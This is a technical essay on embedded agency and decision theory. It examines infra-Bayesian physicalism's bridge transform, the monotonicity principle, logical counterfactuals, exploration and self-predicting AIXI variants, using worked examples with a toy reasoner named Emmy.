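Suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the physical state is a lamp that is either green or red. Emmy has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, so her hypothesis allows any probabilities for 0 and 1. But she has definite beliefs about the lamp's color given each output.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| If the program returns 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
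| If the program returns 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 |

We want to know how much weight θ can put on α = {0, 1}, where the lamp leaves the output open and the world doesn't run the program. Let s be the function that changes every output to 0. Because 0 is in {0, 1}, s keeps all of this weight and moves it to output 0, where the hypothesis allows at most 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red. If s instead changes every output to 1, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. Both pairs of limits apply, so the weight is at most 0.2 for green and 0.3 for red, or 0.5 in total.

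The following contribution reaches that limit. It assumes that the correct output is 0.

| Output | α | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} | 0.5 | 0 |

If s leaves the output at 0, the columns add up to 0.7 and 0.3, as they should. If s changes it to 1, we discard the second row because 1 isn't in {0}. That leaves 0.2 and 0.3, which the hypothesis allows because they are at most 0.2 and 0.8, respectively.

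The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* shows that whenever there is one program with two possible outputs and complete uncertainty about which is correct,

greatest probability that the world doesn't run the program = 1 − total variation distance.

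A simple example shows where the 0.5 comes from. Half the time, a mechanism ignores the program and makes the lamp green with probability 0.4. The other half of the time, it runs the program and makes the lamp green exactly when the output is 0. The lamp is then green with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1, which are Emmy's numbers. No mechanism that runs the program less than half the time could produce them, but one that runs it more often could, for instance by always running it and adding some randomness. So 0.5 is only an upper limit on the probability that the world doesn't run the program.

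### The toy worlds again

A deterministic world program gives a single physical state for each output, so the distance for one program with two outputs is always 0 or 1. We have to state a joint belief for each toy world to apply the formula to it. Let the program be NOT(0) and the physical state be the value of m after a step.

| World | Joint belief | m if NOT(0) were 0 | m if NOT(0) were 1 | Distance | Greatest probability that the world doesn't run NOT(0) |
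|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule world | m is whatever NOT(0) returns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| List world | The list is fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant world | m is 1 regardless | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule world definitely runs NOT(0), while the other two needn't. This matches Chalmers's verdict but not for his reason, since nothing in the table concerns what would happen if o were 1. If we add NOT(1) to the list of programs, the rule world's history still fixes only NOT(0). The largest possible α then contains two possibilities, which both have NOT(0) = 1 but differ on NOT(1). Under the transform, the rule world runs NOT on the input it actually receives, and the unused row of the table doesn't matter.

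With the Solomonoff weights from earlier, the probability that Emmy's world doesn't run NOT(0) is at most about 80%, so the probability that it does is at least about 20%. This result requires applying the transform to each world separately and then combining the answers. Suppose that m equals NOT(0) in one world and the opposite of NOT(0) in another. Both worlds run the program. But if we average the two hypotheses first and forget which world each state came from, m is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever NOT(0) is, so we can't infer the output from m. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by giving each hypothesis its own set of physical states.

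The transform also has a broad notion of running a computation, which doesn't separate the places that run a program from those that only store its result, such as a diary. Any physical fact that would differ with the output is enough, and α describes the whole world without locating the computation in it. We could add programs for the intermediate steps to the list. A diary that records only a conclusion might then leave the results of those steps undetermined, while a brain that works through them would not. But the answer would then depend on which programs we list.

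### Why a single prior fails

Emmy could instead have an ordinary probability distribution over mathematics, which might seem simpler. Suppose she assigns 0.5 to each possible output of the program and believes that the lamp has nothing to do with the program. The world clearly needn't run the program, so the greatest probability that it doesn't should be 1.

Her hypothesis now contains one distribution and the contributions smaller than it. Let w be the weight that θ puts on α = {0, 1}, and let b and c be the weights on {0} and {1}. If s changes every output to 0, it moves w and b to output 0 and discards c. The hypothesis gives output 0 a total of only 0.5, so

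w + b ≤ 0.5.

Changing every output to 1 gives

w + c ≤ 0.5.

Adding these gives 2w + b + c ≤ 1. But if θ is a full probability distribution, w + b + c = 1, so w must be 0. Every full distribution in the transform therefore counts the program as running, even though we assumed that physics was independent of it. Incomplete contributions can still leave the output open, but with a weight of at most 0.5. If Emmy had assigned 0.9 and 0.1 to the outputs, this limit would be 0.1.

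This happens because the second condition lets us replace the mathematics completely, so the hypothesis must allow both certainty that the output is 0 and certainty that it is 1. A 50/50 prior allows neither. Knightian uncertainty solves the problem because its set of distributions includes both extremes.

If Emmy is certain of a program's output, w must be 0 in every contribution. The transform then implies that every world runs the program, even if the program has little to do with physics. So she can only ask whether a world runs NOT(0) if her joint belief leaves the output uncertain, although she worked it out long ago.

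Kosoy and Appel consider whether this makes running a computation subjective, since it seems to depend on what the reasoner knows. They suggest that it might not, because the reasoner is part of the universe. If Emmy knows that NOT(0) is 1, her knowledge is a physical fact that fixes the answer. This is a good reply for a world we already know contains Emmy, but it is less helpful when she is trying to find out which world programs contain her. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open.

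### Finding an agent and choosing its policy

An agent can use the transform to look for itself in a world hypothesis. Let G be the agent's source code, which takes past actions and observations and returns the next action. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent might see a red room and then raise its left or right hand. The agent considers the program "G, having seen a red room" and asks whether the physical world would look different depending on which hand the program chose. If so, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This test replaces the separate program that Hutter needed to extract an observer's data from the world's history.

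The method depends only on whether, or with what probability, a world runs G on a given history, not on how many copies of G it runs. Kosoy thinks the number of copies isn't well defined anyway. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two.

The transform also provides counterfactuals for decisions. A *policy* π specifies an action for every history. To evaluate π, the agent starts with the transformed belief and keeps only the pairs (y, α) consistent with following π. It then calculates the worst expected loss over what remains, and chooses the policy with the lowest result. Unlike functional decision theory, this method doesn't require a diagram of where the agent's algorithm matters, because the joint belief describes how the world varies with G.

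Kosoy and Appel give two definitions of "consistent with following π". In the *naive* version, G must return the action that π specifies on every history. But someone might simulate the agent with false memories. If the agent has to treat every such copy as under its control, it can never trust its memory, so it can't learn from experience.

In the *fair* version, G has to match π only on histories where the world also runs G on every earlier part, G chose the recorded actions, and any results the agent has received from its computer are correct. So if someone woke a copy of Emmy with memories of a life she had never lived, her policy wouldn't have to cover what that copy did. Ordinary sleep causes no trouble, because the sequence of actions and observations continues when she wakes up.

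Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative, but they prove that it gives the same losses as the usual theory in a conventional setting, where the boundary between agent and environment is clear and nothing simulates the agent on false histories. The theorems in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* hold under both definitions, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other.

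### Why absence is impossible to establish

The original transform can show that a world runs a program but never that it doesn't. Suppose θ belongs to the transform and we shrink some of its sets α, always keeping the correct y. The second condition then discards more weight, so what remains is smaller. Since a hypothesis contains everything smaller than its members, the new contribution also belongs to the transform. We can continue until each α contains only the correct y, which means the world runs every program on the list.

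So the probability that the constant world runs NOT(0) could be anything from 0% to 100%. For Emmy's world, the range is about 20% to 100%.

Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world might leave out some finer detail that depends on further computations. In the interview, Kosoy imagines something smaller than quantum fields that encodes suffering people without our knowing. If the transform could rule out a computation, we might have to reverse that conclusion given a more detailed description. In the original version, more detail only narrows the range of answers.

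Despite this caution, a selfish agent can ignore some worlds when it makes decisions. If a world might not run the agent at all, the worst case there is usually that the agent isn't run, and its policy doesn't affect that outcome. Such worlds therefore have little influence on the agent's choice, even though it can't strictly rule out existing in them.

### The monotonicity principle

An agent in this theory has a loss function that depends on which computations the world runs and on their outputs. Suppose the agent would prefer the world not to run some program. It judges its options by the worst case, and in the worst case the world always runs the program, so this preference can never affect what the agent does. We might as well assume that the agent has no such preferences, meaning that for given mathematical facts, running more computations never increases the loss. This assumption is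 called the *monotonicity principle*.

Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. The principle requires the agent to rank having neither experience as worst and having both as best, but it doesn't determine which room the agent prefers.

Oddly, this implies that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and that adding a world causally separate from ours can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad, however unhappy the copy is. Yet most people can imagine lives and worlds they think are worse than nothing, and Kosoy and Appel admit that such preferences seem coherent. They think the most likely explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, though they also consider that something may be wrong with the theory or that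 we should accept the consequences.

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, David Matolcsi objects to the principle. Suppose an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about anything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain huge numbers of people suffering in exactly this way. If further copies of the same suffering add little or nothing to the total harm, one more victim hardly matters. The agent doesn't assume that the quarks are full of children with ice cream, because that would be good, so the ice cream still counts. The agent therefore chooses to create and torture the person.

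The example depends on the premise about copies. Someone who thinks that two identical tortures are twice as bad as one can reject that premise, but Kosoy can't, because the theory doesn't count copies. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian reasoning leads to the principle only if the agent's uncertainty allows any computation to be running somewhere. The theory makes this assumption because of how hypotheses should behave when we add detail. Kosoy conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Kosoy correctly identifies the assumption responsible, but the agent's choice is still just as terrible. The agent can reasonably admit that there might be hidden computations, but it is much less reasonable for it to act as though every bad one were certainly running.

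### A transform that can say no

Ogren presents a revised version, the *conservative* bridge transform, with mathematics that Kosoy devised. It starts with the original transform, now called *liberal*, and selects the contributions whose sets α are as large as possible. It then adds whatever the second condition and the rules about mixtures and smaller contributions require. As a result, a program doesn't run unless the joint belief contains a reason why it must.

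With the joint beliefs in the table, the rule world still runs NOT(0), but the constant and list worlds now definitely don't run it. Emmy gets a single answer of about 20%. The monotonicity principle no longer holds, because an agent can prefer that the world not run some program and act on that preference.

Ogren proves that the answers remain consistent in one important way, as they were in Kosoy and Appel's version. Suppose a world runs a second program only if a first one returns 0, and the first has two possible outputs. The world must then run the first program too, because whether the second one runs reveals the first one's output.

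The new version loses the guarantee that learning more only narrows the possibilities. Ogren's counterexample has two mathematical possibilities, 1 and 2, and one physical state. If Emmy knows nothing about the mathematics, then under the conservative transform it is certain that physics has no connection to it, so α = {1, 2}. If she then learns that possibility 1 is correct, α becomes {1} and the world runs the computation, although nothing physical has changed and the first answer ruled this out. The liberal transform allows both answers at the start, and what she learns only eliminates one of them.

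In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the largest sets. They called it an easy way to escape monotonicity but expected it to interfere with learning. Kosoy now considers the revised version more natural, but still thinks that an agent can't confidently learn that a program isn't running. So Emmy concludes "This world doesn't run NOT(0)" only from what her joint belief includes so far, and she may have to withdraw that conclusion when she adds something.

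### Where the dependence comes from

Both transforms start from a belief about how physics varies with mathematics. For the rule world, we assumed that m is whatever NOT(0) returns. We could equally have assumed that subtraction is unchanged, so that 1 − o is still 1 whatever NOT returns. The two joint beliefs agree about the program's text, its history and all correct mathematics. The rule world certainly runs NOT(0) under the first belief. Under the second it needn't, and according to the conservative transform it doesn't.

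We saw this choice in reavowed's construction, where adding x(A − a) to a program made it depend on A to any degree. We still have to make the choice ourselves when we use the transform. The result also depends on what we treat as mathematics. Kosoy proves that ignoring some of the programs gives the least information about the others, treating their outputs as physical facts gives more, and treating them as mathematics gives the most.

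The quantum application uses more realistic physics. It describes an agent with a memory tape in a quantum environment, leaves the agent's policy completely open, and specifies how the whole system evolves *for each policy*, which is how the dependence gets in. The transform then gives results close to the textbook probabilities. The greatest probability that no version of the agent makes a given observation is close to 1 when the observation is very unlikely under the textbook rule, and close to 0 when it is very likely. This is an encouraging test of the step from dependence to running, but the equations already include the difference each policy makes.

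When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify these connections, Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a prior in which almost any connection is possible, weighted by simplicity, and that evidence then narrows them down. This is plausible when the agent doesn't know the outputs in advance. Someone who types a thousand unfamiliar calculations into a calculator, and later checks the answers by hand, has good evidence that the screen is connected to arithmetic. But no observation can distinguish the two joint beliefs about the rule world, because they differ only in the case where NOT(0) returns 0.

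The problem arises for every deterministic world program, because there is always a joint belief on which the program's history stays the same whatever the mathematical facts are. This belief takes no more text to write down than the world program, and it predicts everything the program predicts. On that belief, even a world full of calculators and brains needn't run any computation on the list. To conclude that the world runs Emmy, we have to add that its history would be different if her source code returned something else, and we can't learn that by running the world program.

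The framework therefore takes counterfactual dependence as an input and doesn't explain it. It does improve on the logical counterfactuals of decision theory in one respect, because Emmy can suppose that NOT(0) is 0 without dividing by zero or reasoning from a contradiction. She keeps only the members of her hypothesis that assign probability zero to the output 1, which works provided that her hypothesis still contains such members. Once someone has specified the dependence, the transform gives a definite rule for what follows from it, even when the dependence is only partial, as with the lamp.

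## What a reasoner inside the world can use

Emmy asks counterfactual questions both to decide whether a world program runs her own computation and to compare the actions she could take. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses the same joint belief for both tasks. But the tasks involve different suppositions, and it is probably a mistake to expect one kind of counterfactual to work for both.

To recognise NOT in a world program, Emmy changes NOT's input and asks what m would be if o were 1. She recognises her own program f, where f(x) = b, in the same way, by varying x. To choose an action, she keeps x fixed, because she has already observed it, and asks what would happen if f returned something other than b.

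Using b in both cases has some merit. If nothing in a world would change with Emmy's output, she can ignore that world when she makes decisions, so we might as well say that it doesn't run her. But a world can depend on her output without running her, as the second box in Newcomb's problem showed. For example, Emmy should be able to rule out a world where a predictor works out her choice by some shortcut and fills the box, but she is never born.

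Interventions on physical variables can't do both jobs either. Forcing Emmy's hand up would not affect a distant copy of her, just as forcing one chip's output did not affect the other chip. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same code and experiences should act as if it were steering both. They point out that the answer depends on how the robot draws the boundary around itself, which is a matter of recognition. So the natural order is for Emmy to find the places that run her program, then work out what would follow if all of them returned something else.

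### What each kind of counterfactual requires

| Method | World program's text | Rerunning the world | Her own code | Ignorance of her output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Needed | Needed, at least for a small region | Needed, to know which transitions to look for | Not needed |
| Substitution | Needed | Needed, after the edit | Needed, to recognise equivalent programs | Not needed for the edit itself |
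| Proof or conditioning | Needed for proofs | Not needed | Needed for proofs | Needed |
| Bridge transform | A joint belief takes its place | Not needed | Needed, as an item on the list of programs | The belief must leave the output open |

The program's text may be the easiest item to get. If Hutter's guess of 20,000 bytes is about right, Emmy could memorise the laws of physics. But Demski and Garrabrant note that she is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. A complete model of herself alone would be as big as she is. So she might know the right program and still be unable to run it.

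Rerunning the whole world also requires its state at some moment. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that nothing inside a world could collect this information. Given any set of past events in a Newtonian universe, the laws allow a history where a particular event follows just after them and another where it doesn't, because something outside the set might interfere. The past events determine whether the later event happens only if we add that they are all the events there were, and no amount of local observation can establish that. In special relativity, what happens here tomorrow depends partly on things whose light hasn't reached us today.

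If Emmy has guessed the right world program, she doesn't need to collect the state by observation, because the program includes its starting state. But a full simulation would have to include Emmy running the simulation, so she would never catch up with the present unless the world allows large shortcuts.

Recognition needs much less. The strong conditional is about what a system does next, so Emmy can take a small region, set its state and apply the transition rule once. She can't check every row of her own table this way, because even 300 components with two values each have about 2 × 10^90 combinations. She would have to check what each component responds to and infer the rest, which is roughly how engineers check a chip.

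### Why Emmy can't count on knowing or not knowing her choice

Emmy needs to be uncertain about the output because, if she knows it, she has no alternatives to compare. Once she is certain that she won't take an option, she can't use proofs or conditioning to find its value, as in the five-and-ten problem. The bridge transform also gives useless answers if her belief about the output is too definite.

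Reasoners can't always work out what they will do. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) shows this with a version of Turing's halting argument. Suppose we number all possible deciders and all yes-or-no questions, count a decider's silence after a time limit as "no", and have a method that predicts every decider's answer within the limit. Someone could then build a contrary decider that takes question k, predicts how decider k would answer it, and gives the opposite answer. If the contrary decider is number 1,000, it would have to answer question 1,000 with the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider. Without a time limit, no method works for every decider, because some never reach a decision and no program can always tell which.

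This result is about methods that work for everyone, so it doesn't rule out Emmy predicting that she will take $10 over $5. Most people could predict that about themselves.

Ismael finds Lloyd's argument peculiar and thinks that speed has little to do with it. A few lines of deterministic code could make a box flash a red light when told it will flash green, and a green light when told it will flash red. A predictor with unlimited information and computing power can predict what the box will do if it keeps the prediction to itself, but not if it has to tell the box. Emmy can't hide a prediction about herself from herself, so if she is in a contrary mood, she can always make it false.

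But someone who just wants the larger bill has no reason to defy a prediction that she will take it. So neither argument guarantees the ignorance of her own choice that proofs and conditioning require, which is why decision theorists added devices like the chicken rule.

Ismael also suggests a more positive view of decisions, as predictions that make themselves true. A machine asked what answer is about to appear on its screen can display anything and be right. In the same way, Emmy can't be wrong about what she is deciding, so she can treat her decision as a free variable and form expectations about everything else by conditioning on it. This describes deliberation well, but it doesn't help her recognise NOT, because she isn't free to decide what NOT(0) is.

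Philosophers also disagree about whether people can assign probabilities to their own options while they deliberate. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi say they can't, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek say they can. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rebuts arguments based on agency and betting, among others. If Spohn and Levi are right, Emmy can't be certain of her action in advance, but she also has no P(A) to put into the usual formula for conditional probability, so she would have to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them.

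### Does simulating oneself add another run?

Suppose Emmy wants to know whether some region of the world would respond to a green room as she would. She has only ever seen red rooms, so she runs her own code on the input "green room" and compares the results. It isn't obvious whether this creates another run of Emmy.

Krumm and Müller (2021) discuss a similar case in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. John Smith is a cook who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. One day he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists had scanned his apartment and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which also computed that he would make this omelette. Krumm and Müller ask whether the computer had to go through something like John's memory of his wife. They think it doesn't matter whether the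 computer finished before or after breakfast.

A universal machine can reproduce the output of any other machine, but they conjecture that for most machines it can do so only by some form of step-by-step simulation. They show that universal machines from standard textbooks work this way, but they haven't proved the conjecture, and even stating it formally has been difficult. There must be some exceptions, since a wasteful program may have an obvious shortcut.

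If Emmy tests a case by simulating herself step by step, the test seems to be another run of her by Chalmers's standard, provided that the simulation would also have made the right transitions from other states. The case missing from the world's history then occurs inside her test, and a complete world program has to include the test. If we added a working NOT gate to the constant world to find out what NOT(1) is, the gate would run NOT, but adding it would not make o and m run NOT. Emmy therefore needs to know where a world runs her as well as whether it does.

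If Emmy has proved that she always takes the larger amount, she can predict her choice between $5 and $10 without her usual deliberation. The proof need not contain anything with the parts and transitions of that deliberation, so for Chalmers it isn't another run of it. The bridge transform doesn't distinguish the proof from another run, just as it didn't distinguish a brain from a diary that records the brain's conclusion.

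*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code, to prove that it is mathematically possible for us to be a simulation that we are running. There would then be two identical instances of us, and according to the paper, asking which is really us is meaningless. For recognition, this is just a world with two correct locations, and when choosing, Emmy should expect both instances to do the same thing.

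### Learning from random actions

Instead of working out counterfactuals, Emmy could occasionally try each action to see what happens. This is *epsilon-exploration*, and the example of the applicant for the security job has already shown one of its weaknesses. Demski and Garrabrant add that exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. To prevent this, they suggest simply making the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

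Even unpredictable exploration fails when the world contains other agents like Emmy. Suppose she plays the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against a copy of herself. Both normally cooperate, and each independently does the opposite in 1% of rounds. When Emmy cooperates, she gets an average of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. When she explores by defecting, she gets 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, because the copy is almost certainly still cooperating. She and the copy both conclude that defecting is better by 1, so they start defecting and each get about 1 per round instead of about 2. Emmy needed to learn how the copy's actions are connected to hers, but exploring independently breaks that connection.

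In a deterministic world, Emmy's "random" choices must come from a calculation. If the copy uses the same random-number generator with the same starting value, the two always explore together. Emmy then gets 2 whenever she cooperates and 1 whenever she defects, so she learns to cooperate. It is hard to see why the right decision should depend on how two random-number generators were set up.

Exploration doesn't help with recognition. A program that occasionally returns 0 for an input of 0 isn't running NOT, so what happens next is evidence about a different program.

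### Drescher's choice machines

Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, argues that an agent like Emmy really chooses even if her world has only one history. In his example, an agent in a deterministic virtual world has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, prefers the fruit and goes towards it. For Drescher, choosing just is this kind of computation. The outcome was settled from the start, but the sum of a list of numbers is also settled before anyone adds them, and the addition still takes place. Drescher's book *Good and Real* makes the same comparison with a spinning motor.

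Drescher then argues that we can have a choice about things we don't cause. Let P be true of the universe's state a billion years ago if, by the laws of physics, that state leads to your right hand being up now. If you want P to have been true, you can just raise your hand. Drescher thinks you have as much choice about P as about your hand, even though you don't change the past or cause it in the usual sense. This fits Lewis's view less well than Dorr's, on which the past would have been slightly different if you had acted differently. Drescher recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on a past fact of this kind.

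One commenter objected to Drescher's description of all events in such a world as unalterable. Your *not* raising your hand may be incompatible with the laws and the past together, but it doesn't follow that not raising your hand is impossible. The commenter thought Drescher's main argument survives this correction, which seems right.

The account explains how choosing can happen in a world with one history, but not how to work out what "would be" the case. Drescher acknowledges that the talk has no formal theory of this and offers only test cases that a good theory should get right. Ordinary experience of moving around is enough for fruit and cliffs, but not for P or a distant copy, since Emmy can't find out by experiment whether the copy would have acted differently.

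### Two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor has proposed two alternatives, both of which start with a robot that learns that its source code is A. The robot chooses action X, feeling that it could have chosen Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. To make sense of that feeling, the robot seems to need a world where A returns Y, which is a logical contradiction.

On the view Taylor calls *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. While the robot is undecided, it can use ordinary "if" statements about each action. Once it knows that it chose X, every statement that begins "if I choose Y" is automatically true and therefore useless. This leaves the robot open to spurious proofs. It also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer who knows what the robot chose has no alternatives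 to compare. Someone replied that this isn't a serious form of relativism, since whoever knows more is more right. But knowing more removes the alternatives, so the reply doesn't explain how a well-informed observer could call a choice bad.

A nonrealist can also accept counterfactual support. A critic argued that if we treat an agent as a function of its observations, we have already accepted facts about what it would do after observations it never makes. Taylor replied that what the agent A returns for a given sensory input is a fact of logic, not a logical counterfactual. This is a good answer, and Emmy can use it. She can deny that there is any fact about what would happen if NOT(0) were 0, and still accept that 1 − o is 0 when o is 1.

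Taylor came to prefer the other alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. One program can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had chosen Y, its code would have been a different program, B. This supposition is consistent, much like changing the rule world's instruction to m := o. It also requires a different past, in which the programmers wrote B and something led them to write it.

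But nothing determines which program B is, as Taylor accepts. One suggestion is a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. That keeps the change small, but Taylor notes that inserting special cases may be a "stupid" way to do it, and something like the troll at the bridge could punish it.

A more worrying objection concerns a robot that repeatedly chooses between left and right and has always received $10 for going left. If its program still went right despite that experience, it would probably belong to a very different world, where going right might pay $100. The robot could then go right in this world because of the payoff in that one. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a reward-maximising program would go right. That may be true, but it doesn't address the critic's point that payoffs in a strange world are little evidence about this one.

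For a distant copy, the answer would depend on why the two are alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* distinguishes agents with a shared origin, such as AI systems built from the same base model, from agents that independently arrived at similar solutions. Supposing that one agent has code B gives us a reason to suppose that the other does too if the same programmers wrote both, but much less reason if two teams wrote the same program independently. Policy-dependent source code also can't help with recognition, because it changes the program Emmy is looking for, and a program that returns 0 for an input of 0 isn't NOT.

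### Universal induction from the inside

Recent work tries to build self-prediction into Solomonoff's method. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies perhaps the most direct such change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. *Joint AIXI* instead applies the universal weighting to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so each hypothesis must predict both. Hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions well gain weight, which makes each action evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory.

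Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can go wrong even in an environment that only returns the agent's latest action, 0 or 1, as its next observation. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. Such sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also show that the problem disappears for deterministic environments if we rescale the probabilities of all possible next symbols to add up to 1. The probability of the correct next observation then approaches 1, whatever the agent does.

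The theorem covers only observations that follow the agent's *actual* actions. If joint AIXI always chooses 0, the theorem guarantees that the agent will learn what follows a 0, but not that it will be right about what would have followed a 1. The agent needs to know both to compare the two actions.

AIXI can't consider a world that contains itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses. *Reflective oracles* fix this by answering questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, which makes agents and environments equally hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach deserves more attention, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle better and better over time. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't model a reasoner smaller than its world.

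*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same device to give its agents a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true universe is among their hypotheses. The agents' predictions then converge to the truth, and agents playing games with one another approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. The paper also defines an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities, but the convergence guarantee applies to the subjective one. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without a grain of truth, a reasoner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and it may fail to identify causal structure.

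All these agents work with a sequence in which some symbols are their actions and the rest are observations, so the setup already specifies which part of the world is the agent. This is reasonable for studying choice, but it leaves out recognition. Wyeth and Hutter treat infra-Bayesian physicalism, which does address recognition, as out of scope.

### The toy worlds and a distant copy

The table below applies three of the methods to the toy worlds and to an exact copy of Emmy who faces the same choice on another continent. In the toy worlds, the letters o and m are variables and 0 is zero. Intervention and substitution test for the whole function NOT, while the conservative version of the bridge transform tests only for NOT(0). The bridge transform gives no separate answer about whether the copy runs Emmy, because it describes the whole world, which already runs her elsewhere. An asterisk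 marks an answer that needs an added assumption, given in the last row.

| Question | Intervention | Substitution | Bridge transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule world run NOT? | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| Does the list world run NOT? | No | No* | No* |
| Does the constant world run NOT? | No | No* | No* |
| Does the distant copy run Emmy? | Yes* | Yes* | No separate answer |
| Would the copy act differently if Emmy did? | No | Yes* | Yes* |
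| Assumption behind the asterisk | Someone has matched the copy's parts to Emmy's | We compare whole functions and can recognise equivalent subprograms | The joint belief specifies how physics varies with the program's output |
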